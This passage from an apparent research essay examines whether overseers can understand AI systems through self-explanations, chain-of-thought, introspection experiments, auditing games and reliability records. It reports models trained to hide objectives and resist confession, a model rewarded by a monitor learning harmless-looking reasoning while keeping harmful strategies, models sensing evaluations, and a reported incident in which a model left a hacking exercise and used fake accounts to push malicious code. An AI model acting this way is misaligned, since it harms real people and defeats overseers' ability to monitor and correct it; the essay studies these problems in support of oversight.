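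They classify Haiku's account of its addition as incomplete but not false. This is too generous. Haiku left out the estimate, but it also reported carrying a 1, a step that does not appear in the graph.

Many researchers themselves take a model's written reasoning on trust. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought, and found that 21.7% had methods or safety arguments that would fail if the reasoning were unfaithful. The same was true of 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

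### When a task is too hard to do without writing

Models can answer many of the questions in these tests without writing anything down, but they may need to write to do harder tasks. A network with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited number of sequential steps before it produces the next token. If a task takes more steps than that, the model has to use what it writes, as a person multiplying two four-digit numbers on paper uses the lines of working. An overseer can then read at least part of the process.

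In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested whether models use their written steps. They took problems that a model had solved correctly, altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. When they changed a number or an operation, Google's Gemma-2-9B gave a wrong answer in only 3.9% of cases on school word problems, but in 64.5% on long arithmetic expressions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate rose from about 12% to about 78%. A small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was less likely to follow the errors, perhaps because it had learned to check its work.

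This is good evidence that the written steps affect the answer on some hard tasks, but not that they describe everything the model does. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) points out that a model can depend on its written steps and still use others it never writes down.

The results for easy tasks can also be read in more than one way. Jia and Mu write that the reasoning there carries no signal, because the model ignores errors in it. But a careful person would also ignore a planted error, and the original steps might still have accurately described how the model solved the problem. Jia and Mu concede elsewhere that their test cannot rule this out.

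Whether a task is hard depends on the model. A problem that one model can solve only by writing out its reasoning may be easy for its successor, so an overseer can't assume that written reasoning will stay as informative after an upgrade. Training can also make written reasoning misleading. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and others in which developers rewarded a model for reasoning that a monitor found acceptable. The model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while it kept using harmful strategies.

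An explanation can also be useful without describing the process. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures how well a second model can predict the first model's answers to related questions, such as whether a slightly different patient has heart disease. The first model's explanations improved these predictions for every model in the study. They also contained information about the model that an outside observer would not have. But good predictions alone don't show that an explanation describes the process, since Haiku's story about carrying also predicts its sums correctly.

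### Whether models can report their internal states

Haiku's reply was wrong about its method of adding, but models might still report some other internal states correctly. This is hard to test in conversation, because models are trained on many human accounts of introspection and can imitate them. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by putting a known state into the model.

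To find the pattern of activity for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded a model's activity when a user asked about dust and subtracted its average activity for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it, added the pattern to its activity and asked whether it noticed anything. To succeed, the model had to report an injection and name the concept. It also had to report the injection before it wrote the word, or it could have inferred the concept from its own output.

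Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. The injections did not make it answer yes more often to unrelated questions, so they had not simply made it more likely to say yes.

Lindsey requires a report of an internal state to be accurate and grounded, meaning that it would change if the state changed. A model that calls itself a transformer is right, but it may say so only because its developers trained it to. The report must also come from inside the model rather than from the model reading its own output, and the model must represent the fact that it is in that state. Lindsey found only indirect evidence that models meet this last condition.

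Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to an overseer's question about why a model did something. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as Claude's own reply and then asked Claude whether it had meant to say it. Claude normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey added the pattern for bread to Claude's activity from before the reply, Claude accepted the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier activity, as a grounded report should. But the experiment also shows that someone who can alter that activity can make a model claim an intention it never had.

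Later work suggests that noticing a change and identifying it are separate abilities. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment with large open models. The models could often detect that something unusual had happened even when they could not identify it. In those cases, their guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a study in which a prompt containing accurate information about how introspection works raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%.

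An overseer could treat such a report as a reason to investigate, but the model's description of what is wrong deserves much less weight. Lindsey could confirm that Claude had detected an injected concept and named it correctly, but could not confirm its further remarks, such as that the thought felt "overly intense". In ordinary use, nobody has injected a known concept, so the overseer cannot directly check even the name.

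### Being told and understanding

Even if a model's account of itself is accurate, an overseer who believes it may know why the model gave its answer without understanding why. In *Testifying Understanding*, Boyd discusses the view that this is true of testimony in general. Linda Zagzebski, for example, holds that a speaker can pass on knowledge but not understanding, because the hearer's own mind has to work out how the pieces fit together. On her view, a good teacher can only recreate the conditions in which understanding tends to arise. Duncan Pritchard imagines telling his young son that faulty wiring burned their house down. The boy now knows the cause, but he doesn't understand why the house burned down because he has no idea how wiring could start a fire.

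Boyd thinks this view is too strong. A boxer who knows how to beat right-handed opponents can learn that left-handers are the same, except that she has to counter their left. She understands this as soon as she hears it, because it fits into connections she has already grasped. Similarly, a developer who has worked on a model for years might understand a one-sentence account that a loan officer could only repeat.

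An explanation that is easy to understand may still be wrong, as Haiku's was. Boyd assumes that speakers understand what they are explaining, but there is little reason to think that Haiku understood how it adds.

Malfatti (2019), in *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?*, argues that a speaker doesn't always need to understand a subject to help others understand it. Lilith, the science teacher in Malfatti's example, is in much the same position as Stella, the creationist professor. She denies that human activity is warming the planet, but for a seminar she reads the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and teaches them well. Malfatti concludes that Lilith understands the theory but not the climate. Her students can come to understand the climate because they trust her and believe what she teaches.

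If Malfatti is right, a model might help an overseer understand it without understanding itself. Suppose a later model had read about Haiku's two paths and repeated that description when someone asked how it added 36 and 59. The report would not be grounded in Lindsey's sense, because the model would give the same report no matter what happened inside the network. If the model did add that way, an overseer could still use the report to understand how it adds. But if retraining changed the method, the model might keep giving the same report.

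Lilith's students are better placed than most people who read a model's account of itself. Lilith took her theory from scientists who had gathered evidence about the climate. Haiku's account of itself also comes from people who knew their subject, but their subject was arithmetic, and they had never studied Haiku.

Elgin thinks people can rely on others and still think for themselves. According to the New Books Network, *Epistemic Ecology* describes how people learn to rely on their community's resources, including shared standards for correcting themselves, and contribute to those resources. For instance, a radiologist who takes a colleague's word can rely on the colleague's training and on the hospital's practice of having a second doctor check difficult scans. Overseers have few comparable standards for what models write about themselves. As one such standard, Barez and colleagues propose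 that anyone who offers written reasoning as an explanation should also report tests of its faithfulness.

### Making a model's account part of an understanding

Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess loan applications, and the model writes that it refused one because the applicant's debts came to 46% of income. On Zagzebski's view, the overseer still has to grasp the explanation for themselves. Boyd quotes a list from Alison Hills of the abilities this involves. The overseer should be able to explain the refusal in their own words, work out what the stated reason implies, and do the same for a similar applicant.

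According to Malfatti's argument, the overseer can use the model's account of itself as a theory of the model, whether or not the model understands itself. But the overseer then needs evidence that the theory fits the model.

As in the earlier loan case, the bank could test the reason the model gave by rerunning the application with lower debts. It also has to look for reasons the model left out. It could take 200 applications that the model approves every time, add a note that the branch manager expects a refusal, and run them again. Suppose the model now refuses 40, and its explanations mention the note in 10 of those. That is 25% of the refusals, and allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 14% and 40%. When a file contains such a note, the overseer should not believe that debts were the whole reason just because the explanation mentions nothing else.

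The bank should also test whether overseers learn anything from the account that they would not have guessed. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a suitable method, in which people predict a model's answers to altered questions with and without its explanation. Most people would guess that lower debts help an applicant, so a correct prediction about debts is weak evidence that the account helped.

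A less obvious reason makes a better test. Suppose the model approves an applicant who has just changed jobs, and writes that the change did not matter because the new job is in the same profession. An overseer who accepts this explanation should expect the model to refuse an otherwise identical applicant whose new job is in a different profession. If the model approves that applicant too, the overseer should stop using the explanation to judge applicants who have changed jobs.

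## Whether overseers can use the explanations they are given

Elgin treats grasp largely as know-how, so researchers can look for it by giving people an explanation and a task that requires using it. Most often, people study an explanation of one or more of a model's outputs and then try to predict what the model will do with inputs they haven't seen.

### Measuring what an explanation adds

Simulatability gain is the accuracy of people's predictions of a model's outputs with an explanation minus their accuracy without it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the same quantity "explanation utility". The subtraction matters because people can often predict a model's outputs fairly well without an explanation. If a classifier correctly classifies 90% of film reviews as positive or negative, anyone who can tell a positive review from a negative one will predict about 90% of its outputs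 without knowing how it works.

Suppose a bank asks an overseer to predict its network's decisions on 100 new applications, first without explanations and then with them. Correct predictions rise from 64 to 66, a simulatability gain of 2 points, while the overseer's average confidence rises from 60% to 85%. Confidence was 4 points below accuracy without the explanations and is 19 points above it with them. The overseer is now much less inclined to check the network, despite predicting it hardly any better.

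Even the 2-point gain may be luck. For example, the overseer might have corrected 12 wrong predictions and changed 10 right ones to wrong. If each of those 22 changes was equally likely to help or hurt, a net gain of 2 or more correct predictions would still occur about 42% of the time.

An overseer with a good explanation can also score 66 out of 100. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Yanda Chen and colleagues recognise that an explanation may imply nothing about some inputs. They want explanations to be precise, so that the predictions people draw from them match the model's behaviour, and general, so that people can apply them to inputs other than the original one. Suppose an explanation implies what the model will do on 40 of the 100 applications, and the overseer predicts 36 of those correctly. The overseer guesses the other 60 and gets 30 right, which again makes 66. But this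 overseer can be 90% confident about the 40 and 50% confident about the rest, and so knows which applications to check.

### Predicting what a model will do

The invented figures are close to a real result. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 volunteers read a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a follow-up question. They predicted again after reading GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

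The gain depended on the follow-up question. Accuracy rose by 6 points on follow-ups that included extra facts but fell by 2 points on those that GPT-3.5 had written. People did best when the explanation contained a criterion that also applied to the new question. One participant relied on a persuasive detail instead and answered incorrectly. The explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, so this participant concluded that GPT-4 would call police officers' work dangerous.

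The volunteers always saw the explanation second, so some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the same question twice. A group that answered twice without any explanation would have shown how much. The study is also small, and a gain of 2 points is only about 15 more right answers in 700.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran an earlier test with tighter controls. Their 32 participants, all students who had taken a computer science or statistics course, predicted the outputs of two networks. One network classified film reviews, and the other estimated from census-style records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants studied 16 examples with the network's outputs, predicted its outputs on new cases, studied the same 16 examples with explanations added, and predicted again. Hase and Bansal chose the cases so that the network was wrong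 as often as it was right, which meant that someone who always gave the true answer would have scored 50%.

Some cases were altered copies of an input whose explanation the participants could see, which tests whether people can work out the effect of a change. Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation. Two gave a clear benefit somewhere:

| Explanation | Where it helped | Gain in accuracy | 95% interval |
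|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Income records | 11.3 points | 2.4 to 20.1 |
| Prototypes (similar known cases) | Altered inputs | 9.5 points | 1.0 to 18.1 |

LIME's gain on film reviews was only 1 point. A short list of weights may suit a record with a few columns, such as age and occupation, better than a sentence whose words affect one another's meaning. Even the two successes need some caution, because Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons by grouping the same responses in two ways. At the usual 5% threshold, about one in 20 comparisons would look like a success by chance even if no explanation helped.

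They also asked participants to rate the explanations. A combination of several methods was among the highest rated, but it didn't clearly improve anyone's predictions. In general, the ratings did not predict which explanations would help.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the "illusion of explanatory depth". People think they know how bicycles and zips work until someone asks them for a detailed explanation, and then, as *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) puts it, their confidence collapses. According to the same paper, Chromik and colleagues found a similar effect with explainable AI in 2021. After reading explanations that seemed easy to understand, people felt they understood the model but did poorly at predicting its decisions in new cases.

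*Perceived System Predictability* (2026) suggests one way the illusion could arise. It develops a questionnaire about how predictable people find a system, and uses it with a system that judged the sentiment of sentences. As the researchers added noise, participants' predictions got worse, but their ratings of the system's predictability stayed the same. The researchers hypothesize that participants formed their own opinion of each sentence, which made them feel they understood the system's judgments.

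If that is right, overseers are most at risk when a model's output agrees with common sense. A loan officer who thinks heavy debts are a good reason to refuse a loan may feel that the network's refusal needs no further explanation, even if the network was responding to the applicant's postcode.

People also fill gaps in an explanation with their own ideas. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) describes interviews about a model that detects fake reviews. When interviewees saw only highlighted words, such as the name of a city, and couldn't work out why the words mattered, they either ignored them or made up reasons unrelated to the model. Descriptions of broader language patterns helped eight of the interviewees think beyond single words. Even then, they tended to accept explanations that matched their own rules of thumb.

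A related mistake is to treat an explanation of one output as a theory of the whole model. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) reports this as a common finding among non-experts. The first overseer in the loan case avoided this mistake by leaving out self-employed applicants.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) discusses research in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It adds that explanations can help people judge their own abilities when they show clearly where the model's reasoning differs from the person's. An explanation that merely reads well doesn't show the overseer this difference.

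A bank can use Rozenblit and Keil's procedure as an easy safeguard. Before asking overseers how well they understand a refusal, it can ask them to write out what would happen if the applicant's debts fell by a third, and why. Someone who had only a feeling of understanding would probably realize this while writing. A poor answer doesn't prove that an overseer lacks understanding, though, since Elgin allows that people can understand something they can't put into words.

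### Following advice and catching mistakes

An overseer often has to decide whether to act on a model's output, which takes more than predicting that output. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) showed that people can be better at predicting a model's output without being better at deciding whether to act on it. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple linear formula. Some saw a formula with two inputs, floor area and number of bathrooms, and others saw one with eight. Half of each group could see the weights, and half saw only the predicted price. The predicted prices were the same for everyone, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

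People who saw the weights of the two-input formula were best at predicting its output. On ordinary apartments, they were no more inclined than others to follow its price estimates, although the formula was more accurate than they were. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the formula priced them far too high. People who could see the weights were less likely to correct this mistake than people who could not.

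The researchers suspected that the weights distracted people from the odd layout. In a later experiment, they told some participants that these apartments were unusual, and the difference between the groups almost disappeared. In another, people gave their own estimate before they saw the model, and those who saw the weights then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. A bank could likewise ask loan officers to record a provisional decision before they see the network's output and its explanation.

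These participants grasped the formula in the sense that they could work out its results. But many didn't realize that a formula based on the number of bathrooms would fail for an apartment with too many bathrooms. On Elgin's account, that is a serious gap, because people who use a model well know which inferences it supports.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, asked whether explanations help people and an AI do better together than either does alone. In most earlier studies, the AI was so much more accurate than the people that their involvement could only lower its accuracy. In a study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87% and the two together 75%. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged the sentiment of beer and book reviews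 or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test.

On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence were right 89% of the time. When they also saw the words that had most influenced the AI, they were right 88% of the time. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either, even when a person had written them.

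The average combines two opposite effects. Explanations generally made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. Suppose the AI is right about 42 of 50 reviews, and an explanation raises people's acceptance of right advice from 95% to 97% and of wrong advice from 40% to 50%. They gain 0.02 × 42 = 0.84 correct answers and lose 0.10 × 8 = 0.80. Their score barely changes, but they accept more of the AI's errors, which the bank employs an overseer to catch.

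Book reviews were an exception. Explaining the AI's recommendations on them improved people's accuracy by 5 points when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people found the AI's mistakes on these reviews obvious and then learned to rely on it less.

Whether an explanation helps also depends on what the overseer already knows. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports how well people could tell whether an AI's solution to a problem was correct. People who knew how to solve the problem did best when they saw only the solution. Those who were familiar with the problem but unsure of themselves did best with arguments both for and against the solution, which also kept false trust lowest. For this group, a summary of the AI's reasoning was the worst kind of explanation. People who had no idea how to solve the problem did better with any of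 the explanations than with none.

The usual one-sided explanation may do the most harm to people with moderate expertise, and many operators are in that group. A loan officer, for example, knows a good deal about credit but cannot be certain whether a particular applicant will repay.

Some experiments have found clearer benefits. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) describes two randomised experiments, one in which factory workers inspected electronic products for defects and a medical one in which participants looked for signs of lung disease. Everyone saw the AI's score, and the half who also saw a heat map did better. A worker who sees a corner of a circuit board highlighted can look there for a scratch. This takes knowledge of circuit boards but no understanding of the model, so the heat map can improve workers' performance without helping them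 understand the model.

Across many experiments, people who see an AI's advice with an explanation do only slightly better on average than people who see the advice alone, and studies with a higher risk of bias tend to report larger gains. The type of explanation doesn't seem to account for the differences. They more likely depend on whether people can check what the explanation points to. For example, people can check whether a highlighted scratch is there, but a highlighted "delicious" in a beer review doesn't settle whether the reviewer liked the beer.

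### Searching for a hidden objective

Unlike the people in these experiments, developers and auditors may have weeks to examine a model and can use many tools, but they often don't know what they are looking for. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set up an auditing game to imitate these conditions. One team trained a language model to exploit known biases in a reward model, a second model that scores answers during training, and to avoid revealing this objective. Other teams, who didn't know the objective, then tried to find it.

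Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, report that three of the four teams succeeded. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says the teams tested the model's behaviour, examined its internal activity and analysed its training data, among other techniques. It concludes that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed. Only one team lacked the samples, so chance or skill could also explain its failure.

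The result therefore gives only weak support to interpretability tools. A team that finds the objective in the training data has learned what the developers taught the model, but it may still not know how the model uses that objective or whether training against it would remove it.

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues built a repeatable version in which an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, replaces the human auditors. They trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests or faking solutions to programming problems. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each time, it could make ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

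| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus changes to the model's activity meant to make it honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus openings that another AI wrote for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus raw text for the model to continue, which another AI wrote | 58.0% |

The two best of these tools treat the model as a black box. Tools that read or change the model's internal activity raised the average success rate on the easiest models from 40.2% to 46.9%. Sparse autoencoders added little overall. On the hardest models, no tool raised the rate by more than 2.1 points over ordinary chat.

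Some tools found relevant evidence that the agent failed to use. One model faked its solutions by writing in the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which are closely related to this behaviour, but the agent went on asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model grew more excitable as a conversation went on. The agent read summaries that described this plainly, but mistook it for an attempt to please the user. In other cases the tools misled the agent. The changes meant to make models honest often made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating those faults.

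These failures closely resemble the second overseer's in the loan case, because the agent had an accurate description but couldn't work out what followed from it. People, or a more capable agent than Haiku 4.5, might do better. The benchmark at least shows that an output can be accurate without being useful.

When the agent succeeded, the tool often worked as a search aid. On one set of models trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts by chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The features suggested a topic, and the agent then questioned the model about AI policy until the bias showed. The features helped the agent find the bias but didn't explain how it arose, and any understanding the agent gained came from the questions it asked next.

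Success with implanted behaviours may not carry over to ordinary ones. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected thousands of odd things that language models do though no one trained them to. For example, in 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers a short program could produce. When the researchers renamed the program's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the original names seem to have misled it.

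The researchers then gave other AI models a transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would alter the behaviour. Some of these predictors could also consult activation oracles, natural-language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders. None of the three tools improved the predictions, and this held for predictors from three different companies.

An implanted objective often shows up in a model's activity as a topic that is out of place in the conversation, so an auditor can look for whatever doesn't belong. But the cause of Gemma's mistake was an ordinary part of the prompt. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. A judge found that the outputs of natural-language autoencoders explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered. In Elgin's terms, the predictors received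 two commitments without the link between them, and that link is most of what someone needs to understand why the model behaved as it did.

Defenders of these tools say that their main use is to suggest hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases, including the one in which Claude answered English questions in Russian, and found that another AI model could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Guessing is easier once somebody has picked out the behaviour and described it well, but the result still means that researchers should compare a tool's suggestions with what a clever person or model would have thought of without the tool.

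The experiment has two limits as evidence about overseers. The predictors could not change the model's activity, so the experiment did not test the interventions that circuit explanations depend on. The predictors were also AI models, not people, and we can't simply substitute AI predictions for human ones. In the GPT-4 experiment, an AI judge's yes-or-no predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time, not much better than a coin toss.

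### Whether prediction shows grasp

A person can predict well without grasping the explanation. Suppose a loan officer has watched the network decide 500 applications and noticed that it refuses nearly everyone whose debts exceed 45% of income. The officer may predict 90% of ordinary decisions from this pattern without reading any explanation. If the explanation implies that a guarantor outweighs heavy debts, the bank can test whether reading it helped by asking the officer to predict the decision for an applicant who has a guarantor and debts at 50% of income.

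Someone can also grasp an explanation but predict badly. In the apartment experiments, people who saw all eight weights made the largest errors in predicting the formula's output. Some may have understood the formula but been unable to multiply and add eight numbers in their heads. A fairer test would give them a calculator, or ask only whether another bathroom would raise the predicted price. The harder test is still the right one for an operator who must decide quickly without a calculator.

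Some behaviour may be impossible for anyone to predict. For example, a language model may call the heroine of a story Sarah, and then Anna after a trivial change to the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues left such cases out because they didn't expect them to be predictable from any property of the model that people can now describe. An overseer who cannot predict the name hasn't failed to understand anything important.

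Stuart (2025), in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, suggests a stricter test, one that looks for skills rather than just abilities. Stuart thinks the many philosophers who identify practical understanding with abilities are too generous, because a person with normal eyesight has the ability to see an X-ray but achieves nothing by seeing it. A radiologist who can find a tumour in the same X-ray has a skill. Skills apply to particular tasks, and people learn them through deliberate practice and have some control over how they use them.

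Stuart holds that someone has pragmatic understanding of a system if they have the skills to manipulate it, or its parts, robustly and successfully for their own goals, and if they are responsible for gaining those skills. A skill is better developed the more often it succeeds and the better it still works when the environment changes. Stuart counts Elgin among the philosophers who already think of understanding in roughly this way, and argues that grasping an explanation is often a skill.

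This helps with the loan officer who relies on a pattern. Using the pattern can count as a skill, since the officer may well have learned it through effort, but the skill is poorly developed if it fails as soon as applicants have guarantors. The bank can't tell that from a single accuracy score. It has to vary the conditions and see how quickly performance falls, as Zimmermann's team did when they made their image task slightly harder and people's accuracy dropped sharply.

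Stuart leaves open whether people must also correctly recognise that they have the skill. This may not matter much in science, since an excellent scientist can lack self-confidence, but it matters a great deal in oversight. An overseer who is right 66% of the time but 85% confident will let through many decisions that a less confident colleague would have checked.

The requirement of responsibility is harder to apply. Stuart includes it because understanding should be an achievement that deserves praise. But if two operators are equally good at spotting a network's errors across all kinds of cases, a hospital has no reason to prefer the one who found it harder to learn. How they learned is still useful evidence, because an operator who has practised on hundreds of varied cases with prompt feedback is more likely to cope with a new kind of scan than one who did well on a single afternoon's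 test.

Skill in using an explanation also doesn't guarantee that the explanation is true. Stuart accepts that chemists who believed in phlogiston could have pragmatic understanding of combustion, since they were skilled at producing and measuring it. An engineer might likewise become very good at steering a model using mislabeled features.

### Other abilities to test

If grasp consists of many skills, overseers should be tested on finding where an explanation fails as well as on prediction. Suppose a hospital gives its radiologists 40 scans with an explanation of the classifier's output for each, and knows from its own experiments that 10 of the explanations are wrong. A radiologist who flags all 40 will catch every wrong explanation without telling any of them apart from the correct ones, so the hospital should subtract the percentage of correct explanations flagged from the percentage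 of wrong ones flagged. A radiologist who catches 7 of the 10 and wrongly flags 3 of the other 30 then scores 70 − 10 = 60 points, while one who flags everything scores zero. Many people failed a small test of this kind when they were shown the two odd apartments.

Developers also have to choose an intervention. *Understanding AI from the Inside* proposes measuring how much more often people repair a model's errors with an explanation than without one. If 12 of 30 engineers succeed without it and 18 of another 30 succeed with it, the difference is 20 percentage points, but the groups are so small that the margin of error is about 25 points either way. The researchers should also test each repair on new inputs, in case it fixed only the errors the engineer had seen. In the example of the two interchangeable units, an engineer who understood that parts of a network can duplicate one another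 would look for the second unit when switching off the first changed nothing.

Revising an explanation after contrary evidence is the ability closest to Elgin's idea of reflective equilibrium. Suppose overseers have learned that the bank's network mostly weighs debts against income. Some then see it unexpectedly refuse one applicant very near the limit. Others see it refuse 8 of 10 low-debt applicants from one district. The first group should change the explanation very little, since one borderline refusal could have many causes. The second should stop applying the explanation to that district and keep using it elsewhere, at least until they have checked other districts.

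The bank can judge whether overseers have taken the new evidence into account by their next 50 predictions, which are harder to fake than a statement that they have. Overseers who predict as before are still taking the explanation on trust. Those who abandon it for every applicant, even where it worked, may not have understood which part of it the district's results contradicted.

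## Whether oversight needs understanding, and whose

Testing overseers in these ways takes time and money. A hospital might prefer to measure its classifier's accuracy and, if it is high enough, tell its radiologists to rely on the classifier. Several philosophers have argued that this would be reasonable.

In 2019, Alex John London used the history of medicine to argue that people can oversee an AI system without understanding how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and they still don't fully know why lithium steadies the moods of people with bipolar disorder. They relied on evidence that the drugs worked. London adds that plausible theories about how a treatment works have often misled doctors. He proposes that regulators check an AI system's accuracy on a specified task and approve it only for that task.

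In 2021, Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma similarly argued that doctors can be justified in believing an opaque algorithm's results if the algorithm is reliable. People can establish its reliability from tests of the software, its record of successes and failures, and expert knowledge, without seeing inside it. Durán and Jongsma add that a justified belief in a result does not settle what a doctor ought to do about it.

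In 2020, Maya Krishnan argued that nobody has a clear account of what interpretability is, and that people want it for other ends, such as preventing discrimination, which they can often reach without it. She seems right about many cases. A bank can look for discrimination by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's district. In the auditing experiments with implanted behaviours, the most successful tools treated the model as a black box.

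But oversight may need understanding even if it does not need interpretability. A regulator who has submitted hundreds of altered applications and can predict how the network will treat new ones has some understanding of it in Elgin's sense, even though nobody has examined its internals. London's proposal also depends on somebody understanding the system's limits. If regulators approve a classifier only for adults, a doctor has to recognise that the approval does not cover a fifteen-year-old.

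### What a good record leaves open

A record of reliability is evidence of how a system will perform in conditions like those of the tests. Suppose a classifier is right about 96% of scans from fixed machines but only 60% of scans from portable ones. If 2% of the test scans come from portable machines, the classifier scores 95%. In a hospital where half the scans are portable, it will score 78%. The hospital could discover this by testing the classifier on its own scans, as London would advise. But unless someone there suspects that the type of machine matters, no one will think to test again when the hospital buys more portable ones.

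Sometimes more tests of the same kind would not help. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Rich Caruana and colleagues recounted in 2015 that one model, made of readable rules, had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. This was true of the records because hospitals had sent such patients straight to intensive care, but sending them home could have killed them. The researchers could delete the asthma rule from the readable model. They decided against using a neural network that was more accurate on the same records, because they had no way of knowing what other patterns of this kind it had learned.

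A defender of reliability can answer that the researchers tested the wrong thing, and that a trial in which doctors acted on the predictions would have exposed the error. But such a trial would have exposed it by harming patients. Someone who knew which factors the network relied on could have warned of the error earlier.

People also need reasons when they have to correct a system that has already failed. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one case, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*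 (2026), the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

A failure rate of 21% is reason enough to stop the tests, but it doesn't show an engineer what to repair. To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replicated the exercise in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. Giving it clearer information about who is real would probably not be enough to prevent the attacks, because it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

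Later models behaved better, and XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason. Better training may have improved the models, or they may have recognised that they were being tested. Both would produce the same test results, but an overseer should expect the good behaviour to continue in ordinary use only if better training caused it.

The second possibility is serious. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of the cases tested, that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. London's comparison with drugs fails here because a drug cannot detect that it is being tested.

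Suppose a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 test runs. If the runs are a fair sample of ordinary use, an overseer can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than 0.3% of the time. But if in 960 of them the model considered that it might be in a test, only 40 runs show how it behaves without that thought, and with those the overseer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 7%. If the thought has no effect on the model's behaviour, all 1,000 runs count. To find out whether it does, overseers need to know something about why the model behaves as it does.

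### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act is one of the few laws that require overseers to understand the systems they oversee. Article 14 requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that lets overseers "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and monitor its operation (European Commission, *Article 14*). Overseers must also be able to interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

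Knowing a system's capacities and limits, as the Article requires, is closer to knowing where a surrogate fails than to knowing how a circuit works. An overseer could learn them entirely from tests, so London could accept the requirement. The Article mentions tools for interpreting a system only as an example of what may help people read its output.

The Article also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, which it describes as a "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Awareness is a weak safeguard, because a loan officer with four minutes for each case can know all about automation bias and still accept whatever the network recommends. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on providers and so does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The bank that uses the system controls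 some of those causes, such as a heavy caseload.

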